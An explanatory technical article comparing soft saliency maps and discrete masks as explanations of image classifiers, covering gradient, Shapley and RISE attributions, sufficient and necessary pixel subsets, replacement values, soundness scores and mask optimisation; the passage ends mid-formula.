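# Discrete Masks and Soft Saliency Maps as Explanations of Image Classifiers

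## What are soft saliency maps and discrete masks?

An image classifier is a computer program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. For one photograph it might return 0.92 for "dog", 0.03 for "wolf" and close to zero for the rest. The output doesn't include reasons, so since the early 2010s researchers have tried to explain it by identifying the part of the picture that led to it. One way is to colour every pixel by how much it matters. Another is to remove most of the pixels and keep a subset that the classifier still labels the same way.

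Papers often call both soft maps and discrete masks saliency maps, although the two differ in ways that matter for understanding what the classifier used. To help distinguish them, we write f for the classifier and x for the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The output f(x) is the list of probabilities, but when only one label is being considered, f(x) can mean the probability of that label.

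### Heat map, dimmed image, cut-out

An *attribution map* gives each pixel a score computed from the classifier. A heat map then displays the scores, typically with red for high and blue for low. Computing the scores does not involve multiplying the photograph by them.

A *soft mask* m also gives each pixel a number, always between 0 and 1, but this number changes the picture. A *discrete mask*, which many papers call binary or hard, does the same with only two values, exactly 0 and exactly 1. One formula covers both:

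masked image = m·x + (1 − m)·b

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, and b is the *replacement value*. A pixel keeps its colour where m = 1 and takes the colour of b where m = 0. Values of m in between blend the two colours, which looks like dimming when b is black. The term *soft saliency map* covers both graded kinds, attribution maps and soft masks.

A photograph shows a brown dog sitting on a lawn. The heat map overlays colour on the photograph, with red on the muzzle and ears, yellow on the chest and blue on the grass. The soft mask, with black as the replacement value, leaves the dog's face at full brightness and darkens the lawn, though the blades of grass are still visible. The discrete mask keeps only the muzzle and one ear and makes everything else black. If a lawn pixel has a green value of 140 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the heat map might give the pixel a score of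 0.2 but would leave its green value unchanged. A soft mask with 0.2 at that pixel reduces the green value to 28, and the discrete mask reduces it to 0.

The dimmed image and the cut-out are both images, so anyone can run the classifier on them. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, consider this the main advantage of masks over pixel attribution, because one can see what the mask deleted and then measure the class probability that remains. A heat map can't be checked this way until someone decides how to turn its colours into changes to the photograph.

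The check depends on the replacement value b, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Common choices are a constant colour, a blurred copy of the image, or noise. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) objects that these produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the result partly measures the classifier's response to a strange picture. It uses a discrete mask in the formula and fills the holes with a generative model, a network that produces plausible content from the surrounding pixels. Kolek and colleagues deliberately avoid that kind of filling, because if the model is good enough to redraw the missing ear, a mask may discard the ear even though the classifier relied on it. Both objections seem right, so a mask is an incomplete explanation unless its replacement value is also given.

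### Where attribution maps come from

The oldest common method uses the gradient, which is how fast the label's score changes as each pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it with a single backward pass through the network and gives each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels.

A gradient can be zero where it plainly should not be. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit for an output of 1. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image x′, for instance an all-black one, to the actual image:

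attribution to pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the black image and the photograph.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that respond to things like object parts. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. In the networks of that time, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph as a coarse heatmap.

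RISE takes a different route to the same kind of picture, and it shows how heat maps and masks connect. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treat the classifier as a sealed box. They multiply the image by thousands of random masks, run the classifier on every masked copy and record the scores. The importance of a pixel λ is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(M·x) | M(λ) = 1 ] ≈ (1 / (E[M]·N)) · Σᵢ f(Mᵢ·x)·Mᵢ(λ)

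Here M is a random mask, N is the number of masks drawn, and E[M] is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. The replacement value is black, so b drops out of the formula.

Suppose RISE uses four masks, each keeping half the pixels of the dog photograph, and the classifier returns 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for "dog". A muzzle pixel visible in the first and second masks scores (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, and a lawn pixel visible in the second and third scores 0.4. A pixel with no influence should score near the average over all four masks, which is 0.45, so the lawn pixel's 0.4 does not indicate moderate importance. Scores on a RISE map are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

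RISE starts from discrete masks but applies soft ones. Switching 50,176 pixels on and off independently would need far too many samples, and small scattered changes can make a classifier's scores jump unexpectedly. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw small grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them by interpolation and shift them at random, which leaves values between 0 and 1. RISE runs the classifier with these random masks and averages them into an attribution map, but it never runs the classifier with the finished map as a mask. A survey of explanation methods for object detectors, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), credits the soft masks with making the maps smooth and more consistent with human explanation. But the smoothness comes from enlarging a coarse grid, so the maps would be smooth whichever parts of the image the classifier used.

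The method of Chang and colleagues also uses both forms. It samples discrete masks but displays a graded map of the probability of keeping or dropping each pixel.

The two lines of work developed in parallel. Gradient maps appeared in 2013, Grad-CAM in 2016 and integrated gradients in 2017. Also in 2017, Fong and Vedaldi searched for a soft mask by solving an optimisation problem. According to Kolek and colleagues, they were the first to search for a mask this way. RISE and the discrete masks of Chang and colleagues followed in 2018. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into one scheme, in which each method removes features, measures some aspect of the model's behaviour, and summarises the result. In the paper's table, RISE sets pixels to zero, measures the prediction, and summarises by the mean score when a pixel is included. Other methods remove features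 in similar ways but summarise by selecting one high-value subset. For removal-based methods, much of the difference between a map and a mask therefore lies in how the result is summarised.

### Cutting a heat map at a threshold

Researchers routinely turn a heat map into a discrete mask by keeping only the pixels above some cutoff. Selvaraju and colleagues set the cutoff at 15% of the map's maximum, while Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, set it at the average value of their soft masks. Simonyan and colleagues started with the top 5% of pixels and used colour segmentation to expand the region, because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of the object.

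In all these cases the purpose was to draw a box around the object and compare it with a box that a person had drawn. This tests whether the map finds the dog, but not whether the pixels above the cutoff are *sufficient*, meaning that the classifier still returns "dog" when everything else has been replaced. Phang and colleagues come close to testing sufficiency with one measure, which crops the photograph to the box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. However, the crop is a full rectangle, including background, rather than the thresholded pixels.

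High-scoring pixels are not necessarily sufficient, even when the attribution method is a good one. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, for another purpose, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole attribution to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all the way along the path. Thresholding the attribution therefore keeps x₁ and returns x₂ to its baseline of 0. The output is then min(1, 0) = 0, the same as when neither input is kept, even though the attributions were correct by the method's own standard and summed to the full change in output. A classifier that needed an ear and a muzzle together could behave in the same way.

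Of course, a thresholded map may turn out to be sufficient. Finding out costs one more run of the classifier, on the cut-out.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose that nearly all the dogs in the training photographs sat on grass, and the classifier learned to rely on the grass. A heat map that highlights the dog's face will then look right but misrepresent what the classifier uses, while an accurate map will highlight the grass and look faulty.

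In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard names for two qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The distinction applies equally to images. Petsiuk and colleagues had already made the same point with the example of a classifier that might detect cows by the grass around them. Scoring that classifier's saliency map against a box that a person drew around the cow measures how well the map agrees with the person.

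Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. In their counterexample, a text system's heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their performance would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

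They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful and want faithfulness judged by degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers measure it with proxies instead, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

### Explaining a finished classifier, or building the mask in

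Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE are all *post hoc* methods, meaning they explain an already trained classifier without changing it.

The alternative is to build the selection into the model. A *selector* network receives the whole image and outputs a mask, and a *predictor* network receives only the masked image and classifies it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual training objective for the pair, which rewards the predictor's probability for the correct label and penalizes the pixels the selector keeps. Two well-known systems, L2X and INVASE, train both networks together. INVASE penalizes every feature kept, whereas L2X sets a hard limit on the number. A selector can also be trained against a classifier that is already trained and frozen, in which case the explanation is post hoc.

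*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) presents P2P, a recent system of the built-in kind. Its selector keeps or blacks out whole superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predictor reached 94.45% accuracy using roughly a fifth of each image, while an ordinary classifier reached 95.79% using the full image.

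This design is appealing because a predictor that receives a blacked-out lawn cannot have used the colour of the grass. But the selector receives the whole photograph, and its choices depend on all of it, including the lawn. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and Vandenhirtz and Vogt quote the line before testing their own model. A new selector and predictor also explain only their own output, so they are little use to a hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already runs. The same design is common for text, where the selector keeps words instead of pixels and researchers call the kept words a rationale.

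## What does each kind of explanation claim?

Suppose a classifier depends on only two patches of a photograph, A and B, and outputs 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. An OR version outputs 1 if A or B is visible, and an AND version outputs 1 only if both are visible. Both versions output 1 for the full photograph, but for different reasons. If patch A were covered, the OR version would still output 1, while the AND version would output 0.

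### Two classifiers, one heat map

Many attribution methods divide the output among the parts of the image. The best-known rule for doing so is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. Start with every patch hidden and reveal them one at a time. Each patch gets credit for the change in output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For patch i among n patches, with v(S) as the output when only the patches in S are visible:

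φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out patch i.

Two patches can appear in only two orders. With the OR classifier, A gets 1 if it appears first, because the output rises from 0 to 1, and 0 if it appears second, because the output is already 1. The average is 0.5. With the AND classifier, A gets 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, which also averages 0.5. B also averages 0.5 with each classifier, so the two heat maps are identical.

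The OR classifier has two minimal sufficient subsets, {A} and {B}, whereas the AND classifier has only one, {A, B}.

Other attribution methods have the same problem. RISE scores each patch by averaging the classifier's scores over the random masks that leave that patch visible. If each patch is visible half the time, A gets 1 under OR and 0.5 under AND. But the average over all masks is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND, so A is 0.25 above average in both cases, and the maps look the same once software has rescaled them.

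The usual defence of Shapley values is that they follow from axioms. Among rules for dividing up an output, only the Shapley value gives nothing to a patch that never changes the output, treats interchangeable patches alike, and adds a patch's shares when two models are added together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the Shapley value is unique only if all of the axioms are required, since other rules satisfy any two of them. It also argues that for models that aren't additive, the values are a poor guide to which changes in the input would change the output most. One of its examples is a model that multiplies its inputs together, as the AND classifier does with A × B. If the d inputs are independent and average zero, each gets the same share, f(x)/d, whatever its value.

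Real classifiers seem to mix the two patterns. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) describe an image classifier's decision as an OR of ANDs, in which any one of several combinations of patches is enough for a confident prediction. They cut each photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For about 80% of the ImageNet validation photographs, ten patches or fewer (about a fifth of the area) were enough. In a photograph of a goldfinch, they found three different regions, each of which the network confidently classified as a goldfinch. A single heat map can't show that any one of these regions is enough, even if it highlights all three.

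### What a mask leaves out

Masks also lose information. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is f = 0.9A + 0.1B, where A and B stand for two image patches and are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the classifier returns "dog" whenever the score is above 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.9 and 0.1, which match the classifier's weights. The only minimal sufficient subset is {A}, so B gets a 0 in the mask, just like a patch of sky that has no influence on the score.

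A classifier with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the same mask. No cutoff recovers the nine-to-one ratio. Requiring the mask to preserve 95% of the score brings B back, but then A and B both get a 1 and look equally important.

Some researchers judge a heat map by whether its scores reflect membership in a sufficient subset. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. In one of its cases, three relevant features have Shapley values of 0.11979 each, while an irrelevant feature has a substantially larger one. In another, six relevant features have the lowest values and two irrelevant ones rank among the highest. This can happen because Shapley values average over many settings of the other features, so a feature that makes no difference to this decision can still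 score high if it matters in other settings. The paper concludes that Shapley values will almost surely mislead people in some uses. That seems right for people who take a high score to mean that the decision rests on that feature, but the problem is less serious for those who want to know a feature's average influence.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete

Hana Chockler and David Kelly of King's College London, with several co-authors, have worked out definitions for masks based on the theory of actual causality, which deals with what it means for one particular event to have caused another. They treat each pixel as a switch, on if it keeps its original colour and off if it takes the replacement value. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, then define three kinds of pixel set for a classifier N and an image x:

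- A *sufficient explanation* is a set S such that N still returns the original label when every pixel outside S is off, and no strict subset of S has this property.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set S such that N returns a different label when the pixels in S are off and all others are on, and no strict subset of S has this property.
- A *complete explanation* is a set that passes both tests, and no strict subset of it passes both.

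These definitions require a sufficient subset to be minimal. Without that requirement, the subset could include any amount of the image that isn't needed, even all of it, since the whole image is always sufficient.

For the toy classifiers, the definitions give the following results. The last column is a graded score described below.

| Classifier | Shapley values of A, B | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Responsibility of A, B |
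|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0.5, 0.5 | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A AND B | 0.5, 0.5 | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | 1, 1 |
| 0.9A + 0.1B, cutoff 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | {A} | {A} | {A} | 1, 0 |

The sufficient sets for OR are the necessary sets for AND, and vice versa. The complete explanation is the same for both, so like the Shapley values, it doesn't distinguish between them.

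Some graded scores preserve the difference between the AND and OR classifiers. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) ranks pixels by *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause of the label that includes the pixel. A cause here amounts to a necessary explanation. Hiding A alone changes the AND classifier's output, so k is 1 and A scores 1. Changing the OR classifier's output requires hiding both patches, so k is 2 and A scores 1/2. Exact responsibility is intractable for real images, so the paper's software approximates it. Rescaling each map to its own maximum would also erase the difference between two patches at 1/2 and two patches at 1.

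On photographs, the definitions can pick out very different amounts of the image. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet50, a standard image network, classified a photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation was tiny, and from it alone the network's confidence in that label was only 0.04. The complete explanation was larger and raised the confidence to 0.757, higher than for the full photograph. With the complete explanation's pixels hidden, the network classified the rest as a toilet seat. Kelly and Chockler had to restore 82% of the image to get back to exactly 0.6.

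Kelly and Chockler used their own tool, ReX, to extract sufficient explanations across three networks and three datasets. These averaged about 4% of the image, while complete explanations that also matched the original confidence needed about 53%. A small sufficient subset may therefore be enough to produce the label while leaving out much of what determined the confidence.

The definitions work less well when the label means that something is absent. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use sufficient and complete explanations on brain scans and skin photographs in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, and find them less insightful for a scan classified as tumour-free. If the classifier also returns "no tumour" for a fully masked scan, the sufficient explanation is the empty set.

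### Minimal need not mean smallest

Suppose a classifier fires if patch A is visible, or if patches B and C are both visible. Then {A} and {B, C} are both *subset-minimal*, because the classifier stops firing if any patch is removed from either set. Only {A} is also *cardinally minimal*, meaning that no smaller set makes the classifier fire. A paper that calls a set "minimal" may mean either property. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses subset-minimality, requiring that no strict subset of the chosen superpixels reach 90% of the original score. It collects several such sets for one photograph.

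An image can have a very large number of subset-minimal sets. Chockler and colleagues imagine a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels (rounded down) are green. If the image is entirely green, any half of its pixels is a sufficient explanation. If the same rule applied to 49 patches, there would be about 63 trillion such explanations, all the same size.

The smallest set is hard to find. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding it is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even with one fixed replacement value. Getting within a reasonable factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard. So when a practical search method returns a small mask, a smaller one may well exist.

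### Sufficient against which replacement?

Bassan and colleagues also distinguish three strengths of sufficiency. The notation f(x_S; z) means the label the classifier returns when the pixels in S come from the image x and the rest come from a replacement image z.

*Baseline sufficiency* uses a single fixed z, such as an all-black image, and requires f(x_S; z) = f(x). *Probabilistic sufficiency* draws z at random from a distribution and requires the label to stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ. *Robust sufficiency* requires the label to stay the same for every z within a distance ε of the original image.

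Suppose a classifier fires if patch A is visible and patch C has a brightness below 0.8 (from 0 to 1). In the photograph, C has a brightness of 0.3. The subset {A} is sufficient against black, because C becomes 0. If C takes a uniformly random brightness between 0 and 1, the classifier fires 80% of the time, so {A} fails a 90% requirement. {A} is robustly sufficient for ε = 0.12, because C stays between 0.18 and 0.42, but not for ε = 0.6, because C can reach 0.9. Over a small range, robust sufficiency can be easier to satisfy than the other two kinds, although it sounds like the strongest.

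Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output a label, along with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pixels at 0.5 or above form the subset. During training, a second pass runs the network on the image with everything outside the subset replaced. The training penalises the network if the label changes or the subset is large. For the main image experiments, an algorithm searched for the most damaging changes outside the subset, with ε = 0.12.

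On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, the subsets averaged 1.42% of the image and stayed sufficient in 99.28% of test cases. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 12.99% and stayed sufficient in 90.43%. On ImageNet they averaged 0.46%, which would be about 230 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, and stayed sufficient in 80.88%. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST, fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and fell by 4.7% on ImageNet.

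The networks' main advantage was speed. They produced a subset for an ImageNet image in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, while three post hoc methods took about two to four and a half minutes. Two of those methods gave subsets that held up more often, 88.94% and 90.92% of the time, but the subsets covered 20% and 79% of the image. The post hoc methods were also explaining ordinarily trained classifiers, so the comparison reflects differences in the classifiers as well as in the explanations.

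The tiny ImageNet subsets are less impressive than they look. Changing each pixel outside the subset by at most 0.12, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves the rest of the photograph quite recognisable. A classifier that resisted such small changes everywhere would pass the test with an empty subset. The test shows that small changes elsewhere don't flip the label. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the classifier could do without the other 99.54% of the picture.

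A further experiment by Bassan and colleagues makes this concrete. They trained MNIST networks with each of the three replacements and tested the subsets against all three. The entries in the last three columns are the percentages of subsets that stayed sufficient:

| Replacement in training | Average subset size | Worst small changes | Random values | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst small changes | 1.42% | 99.28 | 99.32 | 11.82 |
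| Random values | 0.65% | 98.85 | 99.11 | 8.16 |
| All black | 23.69% | 98.91 | 98.38 | 96.52 |

There are ten digits, so a network that always predicted the same one would match about 10% of the time. On a black background, the 1.42% subsets match barely more often than that. Subsets from the network trained with black perform well in all three tests, but they are about seventeen times as large.

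### What one run of the classifier can settle

To check whether a set of pixels is sufficient when all other pixels are replaced with a fixed value, it is enough to run the classifier once on the resulting image. Checking probabilistic sufficiency requires many runs, and checking robust sufficiency requires a search for the worst case or a formal proof.

Minimality is much harder to check, even with a fixed replacement. Kelly and Chockler cite their 2024 proof with Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun that deciding whether a set meets the full definition of a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. A user can confirm in a fraction of a second that a mask is sufficient, but may have no practical way to confirm that it contains nothing unnecessary.

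A heat map that gives A and B scores of 0.5 each doesn't predict the result of any particular run. It can be checked only against an axiom or a test. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy the axiom that the scores add up to the change in output, but if scores of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 do too.

Testing a heat map for sufficiency or necessity requires choices that the map doesn't specify. To compare attribution methods on both properties, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) first rescales each map, setting the top 1% of nonzero scores to 1 and dividing the rest by the smallest of those top scores. It then keeps the pixels above a threshold t and repeats the test for different values of t. The result depends on the map, the rescaling and the threshold. In the OR and AND example, any threshold below 0.5 keeps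 both patches, so both cut-outs pass the sufficiency test and the user still can't tell the classifiers apart.

A built-in mask can support a stronger claim. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a model that generates its mask before it classifies, so that the masked image alone can produce the prediction. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, its masks covered the regions that attribution methods highlighted and often others too. According to the paper, the masks are not a full account of the decision process. They provide a guarantee about what information the classifier had, but it remains difficult to determine whether the excluded regions also held useful information.

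### A verified mask can still mislead

Changing the replacement value can move the mask to a different part of the picture. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show sufficient subsets of an ibex photograph for several replacement values. The network classified every subset as an ibex, but none of them overlapped with the animal. The same happened with a platypus. Only their own method, which switches off the network's internal responses to the hidden pixels instead of replacing those pixels, gave a subset that included part of the animal. They found no replacement value that was consistently best for a given dataset or model.

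Replacement values can also be easy to misreport. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX with its default replacement value of 0 and notes that this isn't necessarily black, because the software applies it after preprocessing the image. With the usual preprocessing, which subtracts an average colour, 0 is closer to grey. The paper also warns that the guarantee holds only for the chosen baseline and that the network's confidence in a sufficient set may be very low.

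Chanchal and colleagues tested whether sufficient subsets remain sufficient on other backgrounds by pasting each subset onto 100 of them. When the backgrounds were photographs of other classes, the subsets found by their method kept the original label only about 20% of the time, even though each subset alone produced at least 90% of the original confidence. Some failures are expected because the other photographs contain evidence for other labels.

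Restoring more of the original photograph can also make a sufficient subset insufficient. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50 classified as a ladybug, the same label it gave the full image. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Image classifiers are therefore not *monotonic*, which means that showing more of the picture can remove a label. This conflicts with the natural reading of a sufficient subset, that the rest of the picture makes no difference.

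A photograph can also have several sufficient subsets. Chockler and colleagues searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for sufficient subsets that don't overlap, using a ResNet50. When a subset only had to preserve the label, 333 photographs had just one, and the most common number was three. When it also had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, 2,052 photographs had just one, so about half still had several. Shitole and colleagues report about two subsets per photograph without overlap and about five if two subsets may share a patch. The first figure is hard to reconcile with another breakdown in the same paper, in which 79% of photographs have exactly one subset without overlap.

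In a tennis photograph, Chockler and colleagues found two sufficient subsets for "tennis racket" that included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. Another consisted of part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only a racket subset would conclude that the classifier works as it should. The shorts subset reveals a flaw in what the network accepts as a racket, but it doesn't show whether the shorts affected the label when the racket was also in view.

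### Masks for the wrong label

A search can find masks that make a classifier return different labels for the same photograph, as Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) show in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. In one example, a network gave the correct label to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird with a probability of at least 0.99, and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" nevertheless raised that label's score to about 0.71. The score is the label's average probability as one reveals the photograph on a grey background, starting with the pixels that the mask ranks highest. The network does give "frog" a high probability for some of these cut-outs, so the mask passes the check, but it does not explain why the network called the photograph a bird.

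Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove false ones. They treat "the classifier thinks this is a frog" as the statement and the mask as its proof. With f as the probability of a label on the full image and g as the average probability on the revealed images, the scores are

completeness = min(g / f, 1)  soundness = min(f / g, 1)

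Small minimum values in the numerators keep negligible probabilities from dominating. Each image gets its worst score over all labels, and these scores are then averaged over images. Both scores are close to 1 when g closely follows f. This completeness is unrelated to Kelly and Chockler's complete explanations or to the axiom that attributions sum to the output.

In one worked example, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". One method's masks reach 0.70 for the desk and 0.29 for the computer. The method's completeness is perfect, but its soundness for the computer is only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.45. With a stronger smoothness penalty, the same method's masks reach 0.65 and 0.15, so completeness for the desk is 0.97 and soundness for the computer is nearly 0.9.

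A low soundness score doesn't always indicate a bad mask. The probabilities of all labels sum to 1, so hiding the desk tends to raise the probability of "computer", and the picture may well contain a computer. This explanation is less plausible for the bird image that the classifier labels "frog" after masking, because that image is unlikely to contain a frog.

Gupta and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and found that two common tricks make explanations much sounder and reduce completeness only slightly. One is the smoothness penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask. The other is to compute a coarse mask and enlarge it. With both tricks, their method scored 0.84 on completeness and 0.84 on soundness. Without the enlargement the scores were 0.86 and 0.58, and with a weaker penalty they were 0.87 and 0.65. Researchers had previously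 justified these tricks by saying they make masks look more natural.

A method can score well on soundness without searching for evidence for wrong labels. A random map scored 0.69, better than the 0.60 of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks, though its completeness was only 0.38. The method of Phang and colleagues matched the best soundness, 0.84, because it returns the same mask for every label and so never searches for evidence for a wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return one mask for all labels, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness didn't fall. A soundness score therefore means little unless the method produces a separate mask for each label.

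A linear classifier helps to explain why smoothness works. Suppose four inputs contribute +2, −1, +2 and −1, and the classifier answers "yes" because the total is positive. Keeping only the two negative inputs gives −2 and the answer "no", so an unrestricted search can justify either answer. If the kept inputs must be two neighbours, every choice gives +1 and the answer "yes". More generally, Gupta and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier's inputs are randomly shuffled, then with high probability some interval of a suitable length supports the true answer and no interval of that length supports the opposite one. They have no such proof for deep networks, and they recommend the two scores as a sanity check, not as evidence that a method is safe to deploy.

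## How is a discrete mask found?

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 discrete masks, a number with 15,105 digits. Masking 49 patches instead of individual pixels reduces this to about 563 trillion, but a computer that ran the classifier a thousand times a second would still need almost 18,000 years to try them all. Practical methods therefore test only a small fraction of the possible masks. Some let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and use gradients to improve it. Some give each pixel a probability of being kept and adjust those probabilities. Others hide parts of the photograph and keep them hidden if the label doesn't change.

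### Optimising a soft mask

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a value that can only be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. *Relaxation* avoids the problem by optimising a soft mask and applying a threshold at the end. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define two versions, which they call games. With m = 1 for a visible pixel and f for the probability of the label, they are

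deletion game: minimise λ·Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(masked image)

preservation game: minimise λ·Σmᵢ − f(masked image)

The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the probability fall sharply, and the preservation game looks for a small region that keeps it high. The parameter λ sets the penalty for each pixel in the region. Each step runs the classifier on the masked image, computes the gradient for every mask value and adjusts the mask slightly. Fong and Vedaldi take 300 steps and usually use blur as the replacement value. Covert and colleagues point out that the relaxation also changes the size penalty from a count of pixels to a sum of soft mask values.

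If the score were a weighted sum of the visible pixels, the best relaxed mask would already be discrete. In the preservation game, a pixel with weight w would contribute w·m − λ·m, which is largest at m = 1 when w is above λ and at m = 0 when it is below. Real classifiers aren't linear, so the best relaxed mask can have values in between. Suppose only one patch matters and the score is √m, so that a dimmed patch already supplies much of the evidence. With λ = 1, the best value is m = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.5. Thresholding then produces a mask that the optimisation never tried. A threshold of 0.5 hides the patch and the score drops to 0, while a threshold of 0.2 shows it fully and the score rises to 1.

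Gradient descent also tends to find masks that fool the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that suppressed the label of a cup by drawing swirls along its rim, and another that added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. To prevent this, they optimise a grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eight times, shift the image randomly by up to three pixels, and add a smoothness penalty called *total variation*. In its squared form, the penalty is

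TV(m) = Σ (mᵢⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (mᵢⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

The penalty is 16 for a solid block of 4 by 4 visible pixels, one for each unit of its border, and 64 for sixteen isolated pixels. But the penalty is also lower for blurry edges than for sharp ones. A drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty if it happens in a single step, but only 0.25 if it happens in four steps of 0.25. The penalty therefore reduces artefacts but also pushes the mask's values away from 0 and 1, which they must eventually take.

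### Two regions and a mask network

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) call the two targets the *smallest sufficient region* and the *smallest destroying region*. These are the smallest sufficient and necessary subsets, except that the test is whether the classifier remains confident. In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region covers parts of one face, including the whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident given only those parts. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from every seal.

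The destroying region seems easier to fake with artefacts. Chang and colleagues saw more of them when they optimised for it. They suspect this is because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a mask can lower one label's probability by raising that of any of the other 999. A mask is less likely to raise the probability of one particular label by accident.

Dabkowski and Gal look for a region that does well on both counts. With M as the mask and f as the probability of the label, they minimise

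λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·average(M) − log f(image with only M visible) + λ₃·f(image with M hidden)^λ₄

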